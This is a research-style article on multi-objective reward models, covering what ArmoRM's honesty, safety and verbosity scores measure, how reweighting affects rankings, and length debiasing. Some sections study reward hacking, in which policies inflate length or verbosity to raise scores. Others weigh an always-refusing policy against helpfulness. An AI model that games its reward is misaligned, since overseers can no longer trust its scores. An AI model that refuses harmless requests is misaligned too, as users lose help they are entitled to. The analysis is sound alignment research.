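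UltraFeedback's version of honesty, which compares confidence with correctness, can pass if the rater knows the right answer. Four answers to one factual question would then show what a score is tracking:

| Answer | Honesty (UltraFeedback's sense) | Truthfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date, stated plainly | High | High | Low |
| Right date, with doubt | Lower | High | High |
| Wrong date, stated plainly | Low | Low | Low |
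| Wrong date, with doubt | High | Low | High |

Adding expressions of doubt to an answer should lower its honesty score if the answer is right and raise it if the answer is wrong. If the score rises in both cases, it measures caution, and if it falls in both, it measures a confident tone.

In an older experiment with a similar design, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an Open Assistant reward model on questions about capital cities, with responses that consisted only of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Since no response contained an answer, the model was penalising doubt without any sign of whether it was justified. People showed a milder form of this bias in the preference data behind the model, where doubtful responses won 9% less often than plain ones. The result shows that preference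 data can teach a reward model to penalise wording that honesty sometimes requires. This model gives only a single score, though, so the result doesn't show how a separate honesty score would behave.

Nobody seems to have published a peer-reviewed audit of each of ArmoRM's nineteen scores. In the closest work, *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained policies on pairs of objectives and graded them with ArmoRM. Policies trained for helpfulness and honesty got lower honesty scores than the model they started from, whatever the balance between the two objectives. Their answers also became long and repetitive. Some policies in this part of the study averaged around 970 words per answer, and over 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence.

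The team then had the same policies answer again with repetition suppressed. The answers were less than half as long, and their honesty scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Truthfulness scores rose similarly. Suppressing repetition doesn't change what a policy has learned, so the honesty score was probably measuring how well the answers were written. Tsoi and Dönmez are more cautious, because the new answers also differed in wording and content and may really have been better. Separating these explanations would require an evaluator other than ArmoRM.

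### Safety

A safety score could track the absence of harmful content, which is what the BeaverTails labels behind ArmoRM's safety score are meant to record. It could also track refusal, or good judgment about when to refuse. The three agree on harmful requests and come apart on harmless ones:

| Request and response | Absence of harm | Refusal | Good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | High | High | High |
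| Harmful, carried out | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmless, refused | High | High | Low |
| Harmless, answered well | High | Low | High |

A test made up only of harmful requests can't show whether a safety score measures harmlessness or refusal. The main evidence on ArmoRM comes from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, which tested it on 1,183 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. ArmoRM's overall score favoured the safe response 84.8% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 76.4%, for responses involving discrimination. These figures also don't show whether ArmoRM favours safe responses because they are harmless or because they are refusals, and they don't isolate its safety score, which is one of nineteen combined into the overall score.

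People's ratings of how safe an answer is don't appear to depend much on cautious wording. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people compared answers from 21 language models and then rated their favourite on seven qualities. Warnings and caveats had almost no association with perceived safety (−0.01 on a standardised scale), while refusal language was associated with lower perceived helpfulness (−0.05). This is mildly encouraging for safety labels from people. But the participants rated only answers they had already chosen, and they considered nearly all of these safe, with an average safety rating of 85 out of 100.

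### Verbosity

A developer who wants shorter answers may read "verbosity" as needless length, but HelpSteer's raters judged length relative to the prompt, whether or not the extra words were useful. A verbosity score might also just reflect the number of words.

A verbosity score could measure word count, length relative to what the prompt calls for, or needless length. Two comparisons would help tell these apart. The first uses the same 200-word answer for a yes-or-no question and a request for an essay. The word count is the same for both, but the other two measures should be higher for the yes-or-no question. The second compares two equally long answers to one prompt, one full of facts and the other repetitive. Only a measure of needless length should differ between them.

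The published evidence doesn't include either comparison for ArmoRM. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies towards higher verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity score rose at every setting they tried. This agreement is weak evidence that the score measures verbosity, because the training signal and ArmoRM's score both came from HelpSteer's ratings and would share any mistakes in them. It also doesn't show that the score measures anything more than length, since a word count would have risen too.

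Length also affects ratings that are named for other qualities. In the PRISM data, people tended to rate longer answers as more "factual and informative". The association was 0.09 when the analysis compared the chosen answer with its rivals and 0.16 when it used the chosen answer's own length. Some of this is surely legitimate, but raters judged both qualities in a single question, so the data can't show how much of the effect comes from judgments of factuality, which length shouldn't influence.

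### What the network knows and what the score uses

A score can't track a quality that the network doesn't detect. Huo and colleagues use probing to test whether a reward model detects a given quality. They freeze the model, take the hidden state from which it computes its reward, and train a linear classifier on that state to predict human labels for the quality. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the quality.

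They published their benchmark in November 2025 and didn't include ArmoRM itself, but they did test FsfairX, the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. The table shows its accuracy on the two-class version, next to a baseline built on the same Llama 3 model:

| Quality | FsfairX | Llama 3 8B baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| Helpfulness | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Correctness | 69.8% | 61.8% |
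| Coherence | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| Complexity | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.5% | 78.3% |

The high score for complexity is probably misleading. Five other reward models, built on several different base models, all scored exactly 90.9% on it. Most likely, about 91% of the test responses have the same label and the classifiers learned to give that label every time. Verbosity shows a similar pattern at 82.2%. The helpfulness score of 66.0% is a modest improvement on always giving the more common label, because the two classes are closer in size (about 42% and 58%).

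FsfairX is most accurate on harmlessness and much less accurate on correctness, where its accuracy was 44.9% on the three-class version. ArmoRM's linear layer uses the same hidden state, so its correctness score is based on limited information. The benchmark has no honesty task.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the reward models with higher probing accuracy produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8. This supports probing as a general test of reward models. It is weaker evidence about individual qualities, because the ten models differed in size and amount of preference data, and a larger model trained on more data may be better at everything.

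Even a perfect probing result would show only that someone could build an honesty score from the hidden state. The score called "honesty" might still use the wrong information.

### When two tests of one quality disagree

Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if the measures agree with each other. The social bias study, from May 2026, examined five reward models in depth (ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward v0.2, INF-ORM, InternLM2 and Eurus) and tested them for gender bias in two ways.

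WinoGender consists of sentences about people at work, in versions that differ only in the pronoun. ArmoRM preferred the female version over the male one in about 51% of 240 pairs, the most even result of the five models. StereoSet offers two ways to continue a passage, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. On its 242 gender pairs, ArmoRM chose the stereotype about 67% of the time, the strongest such preference of the five, so a developer who ran only WinoGender would have wrongly judged the model unbiased.

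ArmoRM isn't a special case. Across 16 reward models, the size of the bias on one test correlated only weakly with its size on the other (rank correlation 0.38, which could be chance). The tests may well measure different things, since a model can score "he" and "she" equally and still score a stereotyped sentence higher. If so, "gender bias" is too broad a name for a single score, as is "honesty", which covers both calibration and not lying.

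The wording of a test also affects its results. On one set of everyday moral judgments, INF-ORM's accuracy was 39.4% with the study's standard prompt and 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction. An audit of named scores that used only one format could therefore make a good score look bad.

### Scores that rise and fall together

People who like a response overall tend to rate it higher on everything. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for it in language models. It could have affected HelpSteer's ratings, because one person gave all five ratings for each response.

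Judge models can show an extreme form of it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries on several qualities in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The first score was in GPT-4's context when it wrote the second. UltraFeedback avoided this by asking about one objective at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges rubric criteria separately for the same reason. However, a judge can still form the same overall impression in each separate request.

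Scores for different traits can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good responses are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that twelve judge models' trait scores for essays had raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because able writers do well on every trait. After a statistical model accounted for differences in writers' ability, the average correlation was 0.264. For trained human raters, the correlation ranged from almost zero to about the same level as the judges.

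ArmoRM's scores need to be read with the same care. Tsoi and Dönmez scored one answer to each of 400 prompts and correlated each objective with helpfulness. The HelpSteer raters' own correlations, from different responses, are alongside:

| Objective | HelpSteer raters | ArmoRM's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | −0.16 |
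| Instruction following | – | 0.88 |
| Honesty | – | 0.85 |
| Truthfulness | – | 0.81 |

ArmoRM clearly separates complexity and verbosity from helpfulness. It barely separates correctness from helpfulness, and separates honesty only slightly better. Some of the increase in correlation over the raters' scores is to be expected, because random errors in ratings weaken correlations and a model that predicts average ratings leaves those errors out. But in 18% of UltraFeedback pairs, GPT-4 rated one response higher on honesty and the other higher on helpfulness, so the two aren't interchangeable in the training data.

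Shared movement of this kind undermines explanations such as "it won on honesty". In an invented example, response A beats response B by 0.18:

| Objective | Weight | A's lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Truthfulness | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Honesty | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | | | **0.18** |

Honesty accounts for two-thirds of A's lead. But suppose A made a better overall impression, and this raised all three of its scores by 0.15. Then only 0.05 of its lead on the honesty score is specific to honesty, which after weighting contributes 0.03, or a sixth of the total lead. The other 0.15 of the total reflects general quality, and most of it appears in the honesty row because honesty has the largest weight.

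The PRISM data suggest that ratings also carry information about specific qualities. Participants had stated beforehand which qualities mattered to them, and they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people had found strong on those qualities. The effect disappeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu paired each stated priority with the wrong quality. With the correct pairings, part of the effect remained after they removed the overall impression common to all seven qualities. A developer could likewise subtract what the scores in a reward vector have in common and explain only what is left.

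### Reading contributions off a weighted sum

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested a related kind of explanation, called linear attribution, on Skywork-Reward v0.2 and ArmoRM. A reward model's final hidden state is the sum of what its layers add, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. With 32 layers of two components each, there are 64 contributions, plus a starting value.

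A large contribution needn't mean that the score depends on the component. To measure dependence, Nadaf replaced a component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how much the score changed. If attribution were a good guide, components with large contributions would also produce large changes. The rank correlations between the two were as follows:

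| Test pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

Attribution didn't predict causal importance in either model. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing one in the first layer changed the score by 30.31. Nadaf's explanation is that other routes through the network can make up for a late component, while everything later depends on the early ones.

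The evidence is thin because each correlation is based on only one preference pair. The contributions also come from layers, not named objectives. For ArmoRM, Nadaf averaged the nineteen objectives into one, which ignores the gating network's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ArmoRM's honesty contribution is wrong.

Nadaf also used contrasting examples to find directions in each network's activity for qualities such as confidence and hedging, and then pushed the activity along them. Pushing towards "confidence" raised Skywork's score by 0.77 per step, and pushing towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71. In ArmoRM the two effects were equal, though tiny. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raised the score by almost the same amount, so the two directions may mostly capture something the examples had in common rather than the qualities they are named after.

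Attributing ArmoRM's overall score to its objectives is safer than attributing a score to layers, because the weighted sum is the final step. If the honesty score rose by 0.1 with an effective weight of 0.3 and the other scores stayed the same, the overall score would rise by exactly 0.03. But a policy can only change its response, and any change to the response alters the hidden state that all nineteen scores share. Removing a false claim would probably raise truthfulness, correctness and helpfulness along with honesty. A contribution of 0.12 from honesty therefore doesn't mean that a less honest version of the response would have scored 0.12 lower. Measuring that difference requires writing a less honest version, keeping everything else the same, and scoring it.

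## Whether changing the weights has the intended effect

Developers who split a reward into parts expect to be able to change their priorities later by changing the weights. This could mean that new weights change which responses rank highest, that they change the policy trained on the new score, or that users can choose their own priorities when they make a request. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

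### Changing which response wins

Changing the weights changes a weighted sum by simple arithmetic, but developers need to test whether the responses that move up are the ones they had in mind. Yifan Wang and colleagues tested this with their sparse experts, which are trained to specialise and to disagree with one another. They used Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which each prompt has two responses and two attributes, such as clarity and creativity. The better response for one attribute is the worse one for the other, so a reward model without information about which attribute matters can rank the responses correctly for only one of them.

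The test had four steps:

1. Train a reward model with ten experts on about 18,300 examples, adding a sentence to each prompt that states the wanted attribute.
2. For each attribute, find the matching expert. This is the one whose 100 most heavily weighted validation examples include the largest share for that attribute.
3. Remove the added sentences, so that only the weights can indicate what to prefer.
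4. Set the matching expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and scale the other weights so that the total stays at 1.

The team compared each verdict with the one the model gave when the matching expert had no weight:

desired flip rate = wrong verdicts that became right / all verdicts that had been wrong

undesired flip rate = right verdicts that became wrong / all verdicts that had been right

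With full weight on the matching expert, the desired flip rate was above 60%. Averaged over the four weights and 17 attributes, the rate was 4.2 points higher than the best alternative's. The team also reports few undesired flips.

The 60% means little without the low rate of undesired flips, because an expert whose judgments were unrelated to the rest of the model's would correct about half of the wrong verdicts by chance but also reverse about half of the right ones. Even experts picked at random changed many verdicts in this test. At full weight, the other nine experts no longer count, so the developer has replaced the reward model with one expert instead of adjusting a balance. The training prompts also stated the wanted attribute, which ordinary preference data rarely do.

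### Learning new weights from 50 examples

A harder test used reward models trained on general preference data, without RPR's attributes. For each of seven attributes, including humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, the team used 50 examples to update each model's gating network while keeping its experts frozen.

| Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |
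| SARM, built on a sparse autoencoder | 48.8% | 64.1% | 15.3 |
| Ordinary experts | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.6 |

The sparse and ordinary experts have the same architecture and were adapted in the same way, so the difference between them comes from the training terms that keep experts distinct. The size of this difference depends on the data. When trained on votes from LMArena, the sparse experts gained 21.8 points and the ordinary experts gained 16.4, and an ensemble of 20 separate reward models ended slightly ahead of the sparse experts.

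A developer could not have worked out from the experts' names which weights to change. Adapting to "innovativeness" most increased the weight of an expert described as handling questions with a factual error, logical fallacy or absurd premise. Wang and colleagues consider such associations plausible, but few developers would have predicted this one. The adaptation worked because it used examples of the desired preference.

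### Why ArmoRM barely moved

ArmoRM's accuracy didn't change at all on five of the seven attributes. The team doesn't explain why, so any explanation has to be inferred from ArmoRM's design.

The result for humour suggests one reason why changing the weights can fail. ArmoRM scored the funnier response higher only 14% of the time, so reversing its rankings would have given 86% accuracy. Its gating network can't reverse them because it can't produce negative weights. None of the nineteen objectives is humour, and most of the scores rise and fall together. If they are all higher for the serious response, every set of positive weights will rank that response first. The sparse experts' weights are also positive, but those experts disagree often enough for at least one of them to score the funnier response higher.

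The adaptation procedure may also have been a poor fit for ArmoRM. The model's overall scores lie so close together that its original training multiplied their differences by about 100. Without a similar adjustment, adapting on 50 examples might have barely changed the gating network, which would also be consistent with the five exact zeros. Scoring the RPR pairs on each of the nineteen objectives separately would help decide between these explanations by showing whether any objective favoured the funnier responses.

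ArmoRM's weights can adapt somewhat. In another of the team's tests, with five simulated users, its accuracy rose by 1.2 points after adaptation. Sparse experts gained 2.5 points, while ordinary experts lost 0.7.

### From new rankings to new policies

Changing how a reward model ranks responses may still have little effect on a policy trained with it. The team used two adapted versions of their sparse reward model, one for creativity and one for scientific rigour, to train a small Llama policy for 1,000 steps each. A judge model compared each resulting policy with one trained on the unadapted reward. The creativity policy won 53.0% of comparisons on creativity and lost 45.5%, while the rigour policy won 52.0% on rigour and lost 44.5%. Both also won slightly more often on overall quality.

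These effects are modest given that adaptation had raised the reward model's accuracy on creativity by 31 points. With only 200 test prompts, leads of 7.5 points could easily be due to chance. Policies can also move in the wrong direction, as Tsoi and Dönmez's did on honesty.

Objectives compete, which is part of the difficulty. A policy that answers more requests in detail will be more helpful but will probably answer some that it should have refused. Economists call an option Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The set of these options is the Pareto front. If a policy is not on the front, a developer can improve one objective without making another worse. Once it is on the front, improving one objective makes another worse, and the developer has to choose which compromise to accept.

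### A compromise that no weights select

Weights are the usual way to make that choice, but some compromises on the front are out of their reach. Suppose a developer can train three policies, with these average scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 1 | 0 | **0.8** | **0.5** | 0.2 |
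| Always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | **0.5** | **0.8** |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal. The balanced policy is safer than the one that always complies and more helpful than the one that always refuses, but no choice of weights gives it the highest overall score. If helpfulness has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the policy that always complies scores *w*, the one that always refuses scores 1 − *w*, and the balanced one scores 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores higher than the balanced one.

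The weights also don't give gradual control here. Moving *w* from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the choice from a policy that always complies to one that always refuses, and no value in between selects a milder policy. If the balanced policy scored 0.6 on both objectives instead, it would win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can therefore select a compromise only if it scores better than a simple average of the extremes.

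If only the averages matter, the balanced policy deserves to lose, because choosing between the extremes at random for each request would average 0.5 on both objectives. But choosing at random would also refuse half of the harmless requests and fully comply with half of the dangerous ones. A developer may reasonably prefer a lower average with fewer severe failures.

### Setting a minimum

An alternative to weighting the objectives is to maximise one and require the others to stay above a minimum. For example, maximising helpfulness while requiring safety of at least 0.3 rules out the policy that always complies. Of the two that remain, the balanced policy is more helpful, so this method selects it, which no choice of weights could do.

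*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies this idea to language models with an algorithm called MOPO, which maximises a primary objective while keeping the secondary ones above thresholds that the developer can adjust. Agnihotri reports that MOPO works on models with billions of parameters and isn't sensitive to its settings. A common way to enforce such limits in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty whenever a policy breaks one, but these methods often enforce the limits weakly or oscillate during training.

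A minimum is also easier to explain than a weight if the score's scale has a clear meaning. Requiring an average of 3 out of 4 for safety makes sense if raters defined what a 3 means, but a minimum of 3 on a Bradley–Terry score would be arbitrary because those scores have no fixed zero. An average can still meet the minimum despite rare failures. If nine responses in ten score 4 for safety and the tenth scores 0, the average is 3.6.

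### Putting objectives in strict order

For some objectives, no choice of weights seems right. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, object that a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on a minor objective make up for a loss on a major one. For example, being short does not make up for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Their method, LMOPD, ranks the objectives instead of weighting them.

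It starts by training specialist policies, such as one for reasoning and one for conciseness, and then uses them to teach a single student policy:

1. The student writes several answers to a problem.
2. LMOPD checks each answer against the objectives in order of priority. An answer fails on correctness if it is wrong, and on a graded objective such as conciseness if it scores below the average for that problem.
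3. The specialist for the first failed objective becomes the teacher for that answer, and training moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's. An answer that passes every check needs no correction.
4. If part of a correction would work against a specialist with higher priority, LMOPD removes that part.

A wrong answer therefore gets a lesson in correctness, however long it is, and only a correct and well-reasoned answer gets one in brevity.

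Jang and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, compared LMOPD with GDPO, a method that keeps weights but puts each reward on the same scale first:

normalised reward = (reward − average for the prompt) / standard deviation for the prompt

Without normalisation, a reward that varies a lot can dominate one that varies little, whatever their weights. But normalising also magnifies small differences. Suppose half the answers to a problem are correct, and their conciseness scores are either 0.78 or 0.82. After normalisation, if the weights are equal, that gap of 0.04 counts as much as the gap between right and wrong, which may not be what the developer intended.

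The comparison used a model with 30 billion parameters and problems from three mathematics competitions. The last two columns show how much of the specialists' improvement each policy kept, where 0% matches the starting model and 100% matches the best specialist.

| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning-quality gain kept | Conciseness gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
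| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9% | −154% | 356% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times as heavily | 70.0% | −2% | 91% |
| LMOPD | 74.5% | 103% | 47% |

With equal weights, GDPO cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Putting a much larger weight on correctness recovered most of the lost accuracy, so changing the weights worked in the intended direction. Still, only LMOPD became more accurate than the starting model.

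LMOPD's result on conciseness is less impressive than it looks in the table. The reasoning specialist, which was never trained to be brief, already had 39% of the conciseness gain, so teaching brevity as well added only about 8 percentage points. In a longer test with four specialists and five objectives, LMOPD kept 91% of the gain in accuracy and 89% of the gain in correct reasoning. It did slightly worse than the starting model on verification and efficiency, the third and fourth objectives. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order of priority can leave the lower objectives neglected.

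A strict order that puts safety first can also be too strict. Among the three invented policies, it selects the one that always refuses, because no gain in helpfulness can justify any loss of safety. LMOPD avoids this problem for correctness by treating it as pass or fail before moving to the next objective. A developer could do the same for safety by setting a minimum that counts as safe enough.

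### Letting users choose

All these methods build one compromise into the policy, and changing it means training again. SteerLM, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, instead trains a policy to take the wanted ratings as part of the request. Zhilin Wang and colleagues used it with HelpSteer in three steps:

1. They trained a model to predict ratings for responses, such as correctness and verbosity.
2. They used it to rate every response in a training set of conversations.
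3. They trained the policy to write each response given the prompt and those ratings.

During training, requests for a verbosity of 0 are paired with very short responses and requests for a verbosity of 4 with long ones, so the policy learns to associate each number with a style. A user can then ask for different numbers with no retraining needed.

In the team's demonstration, raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 characters to 1,125. Raising the requested complexity had much less effect on the text's reading level, which rose from grade 8.5 in American schools to grade 9.1. The reading-level formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it may miss part of the change. When asked what gravity is, the policy at low complexity described a force that pulls things together, while at high complexity it mentioned the curvature of spacetime.

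The demonstration shows that responses moved in the requested direction but not how closely they matched the request. The team didn't report how often a request for a 2 produced a response that raters would give a 2, or whether the other qualities stayed constant. An experiment that left out one kind of rating at a time suggests that the controls overlap. Leaving out the correctness ratings lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, the test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.547, while leaving out only the verbosity ratings lowered it to 0.522.

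### SteerLM 2.0

NVIDIA's team recognised that nothing in the original method forces a response to have the requested ratings, because the policy only imitates examples. Their paper on HelpSteer2 therefore introduced SteerLM 2.0, which uses a reward model to check the responses. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(response | prompt, ratings) ∝ P(ratings | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The last term is how likely an ordinary language model is to write the response. The term before it is how likely the response is to have the requested ratings, which the team estimated from the reward model's predictions. Suppose an ordinary model would write response A with probability 0.6 and response B with probability 0.2, but A has the requested ratings with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6. The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the policy should write B twice as often as A. The team sampled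 ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, trained the policy towards these proportions, then repeated the process.

MT Bench scores rose from 8.17 with the original SteerLM to 8.24 after one round of SteerLM 2.0 and 8.28 after two. But Wang and colleagues tested only one set of requested ratings, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Their results show that SteerLM 2.0 can produce a slightly better general policy, but not whether it follows other requested ratings better, which is what it was developed to do.

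### Directions and targets

Directional Preference Alignment, a 2024 method from a team that overlaps with ArmoRM's, takes a direction of preference as input instead of a set of ratings. With two objectives, a direction is an arrow on a chart with one objective on each axis. An arrow that points mostly towards helpfulness and slightly away from verbosity represents a preference for more helpful answers, with some pressure to keep them short. Yifan Wang and colleagues group the method with others that handle new preferences by reweighting existing attributes. They describe such methods as effective but dependent on costly annotation.

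A direction suits users who know what they want more of but have no particular amount in mind. Because it is in effect a set of relative weights, users can't use it to request a moderate amount of verbosity, as they can with SteerLM.

Later work has moved the choice of trade-off out of the policy. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model scores several candidate responses on each attribute, and the system returns the one whose scores are closest to the user's target. Suppose a user wants the maximum of 1 for helpfulness and a moderate 0.5 for verbosity. A response that scores 1 on both is 0.5 away from the target, so the system would instead return one that scores 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity, which is only 0.25 away. The user can change the target at any time, and the system only has to recalculate the distances.

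Adams and colleagues turned HelpSteer2 into a test of this ability, with 3,125 possible targets, and report that their method beat the alternatives they tried. But choosing among finished responses is easier than writing one to match a target. If every candidate is long, a user who asks for a short answer will still get a long one.

### Objectives that move together

None of these methods can easily separate qualities that nearly always occur together. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so only 11% of the variation in one is independent of the other. A SteerLM user can ask for a helpfulness of 4 and a correctness of 1, but the training data contain hardly any such responses.

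The same problem weakens the effect of changing the weights. Tsoi and Dönmez measured a correlation of 0.85 between ArmoRM's honesty and helpfulness scores. If the two scores vary by the same amount and a developer changes the weights from 50% each to 80% honesty and 20% helpfulness, the old and new overall scores have a correlation of about 0.99, so even this large change would leave most rankings as they were. The correlation between honesty and helpfulness could be lower among responses to a single prompt, in which case changing the weights would have more effect.

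A policy trained on the new score would become more helpful as well as more honest, because most ways of raising the honesty score also raise the helpfulness score. If the two scores are linearly related, choosing responses whose honesty scores are one standard deviation above average would raise helpfulness by about 0.85 standard deviations. The developer might welcome this, but it isn't the intended effect of changing the weight.

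Correlated objectives also distort the distance to a target. HelpSteer2 has five attributes, with helpfulness and correctness counted separately, so a generally poor response is penalised twice for much the same fault, while a response of the wrong length is penalised only once, under verbosity. Someone who cares mainly about length would need to give verbosity extra weight, which the method allows.

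To raise honesty alone, a developer would have to reward only the part of the honesty score that helpfulness doesn't predict, much as ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment removes the part of each score that verbosity predicts. With a correlation of 0.85, the rewarded part would be about 28% of the variation in honesty scores. It would include all the real differences between honesty and helpfulness, but also the reward model's errors, and training would reward both.

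## Whether splitting the reward reduces reward hacking

ArmoRM's creators hoped that a reward with visible parts would be harder to hack. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a single score and several ratings on one shared network, argue that a policy scored on several qualities has to balance them all, so poor answers that still score highly should be harder to write. In their example, the policy can't maximise the overall score by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity.

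### Noticing hacking and preventing it

Separate scores for each objective can help a developer notice reward hacking. Suppose the average verbosity score rises from 0.45 to 0.80 during training, while helpfulness and correctness stay near 0.70. If verbosity has a weight of 0.2, the overall score rises by 0.07, and the developer can see that nearly all the gain comes from longer answers. With a single-score reward model, the same run would look like progress. But even with separate scores, the policy will keep writing longer answers until someone changes the reward.

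To notice reward hacking, a developer also needs the scores to move separately. ArmoRM's correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.98, so a trick that inflates one will probably inflate the other, and the developer will see both rise, as they would if the answers had improved.

Some damage doesn't show up in the component scores. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train a policy on a weighted sum of their component scores, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although correctness had the largest weight. The team suspects drift caused by a shortage of multiple-choice prompts, but the drop could also be due to reward hacking.

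Drift seems a better description than reward hacking, because the policy's MT Bench score rose and its answers did not get longer. The team's other policy was trained on preference pairs chosen with the same sum, and its TruthfulQA score stayed at 0.63, which also suggests drift. But that run used different prompts and a different training method, so it doesn't rule out hacking. Fact-checking the first policy's written answers from before and after training, and comparing the results with its correctness scores, would make this clearer.

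### Removing length from the reward

The clearest case of splitting a reward to prevent hacking concerns length. *ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both learn from ordinary preference pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses their sum. Training adds a further penalty:

length penalty = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

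This quantity is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with the number of tokens and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The length score therefore accounts for whatever part of people's choices length can explain. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

Suppose a short answer scores 1.2 for quality and 0.3 for length, and a long one scores 1.0 and 0.9. The long answer has the higher total, 1.9 to 1.5, but the short one ranks higher when the length score is removed.

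ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. For each policy, the team plotted the average length of its answers and how often they beat the starting model's. At a given length, policies trained with ODIN won more often than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter had a larger tuning budget. Penalizing each token also helped, but less. Holding the policy closer to its starting point kept answers short but made them win less often.

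ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment has the same aim but corrects finished scores, whereas ODIN trains the network to separate length from quality. ODIN points out that the relation between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning, as the policy's answers change. ArmoRM's fixed multiples can't adjust to those changes. ODIN's quality score may also start to depend on length when answers differ from its training data.

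ODIN prevents hacking by removing a part of the reward, so it isn't evidence that keeping more parts helps. It also works only for a fault that someone has already identified and can measure. Flattery, for example, has no measure as simple as a token count is for length.

### Length bias since 2024

Length bias is still a problem, though Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models penalise longer answers rather than favouring them. On RewardBench 2, they measured a rank correlation between score and length of 0.37 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. Their correction for length bias, fitted on other data, raised the first figure to 0.44, so such a correction can make the bias worse on unfamiliar responses.

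*BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs from human votes in which people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors longer responses will get these pairs wrong, whether or not longer answers generally deserve to win.

Reward models can also favour features that a length correction doesn't target. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text as well as characters. If a developer removes only the reward for length, the policy may increase one of the other features instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "single-axis bias mitigations redirect optimization pressure".

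### How easy criteria make up for an essential one

Splitting the reward does not force a policy to do well on every part when the parts are combined in a weighted sum, the most common method, because a high score on one part makes up for a low score on another. A rubric with many easy criteria gives the policy many ways to offset low scores.

Suppose a parent writes that their three-week-old baby has a fever. Answer A says that the baby needs urgent care and why. Answer B gives plenty of advice but never says to seek care. The criteria and weights here are invented:

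| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs urgent care | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that fever is riskier at this age | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends regular feeds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends light clothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests writing down each reading | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | 9 in total | **0.56** | **0.67** |
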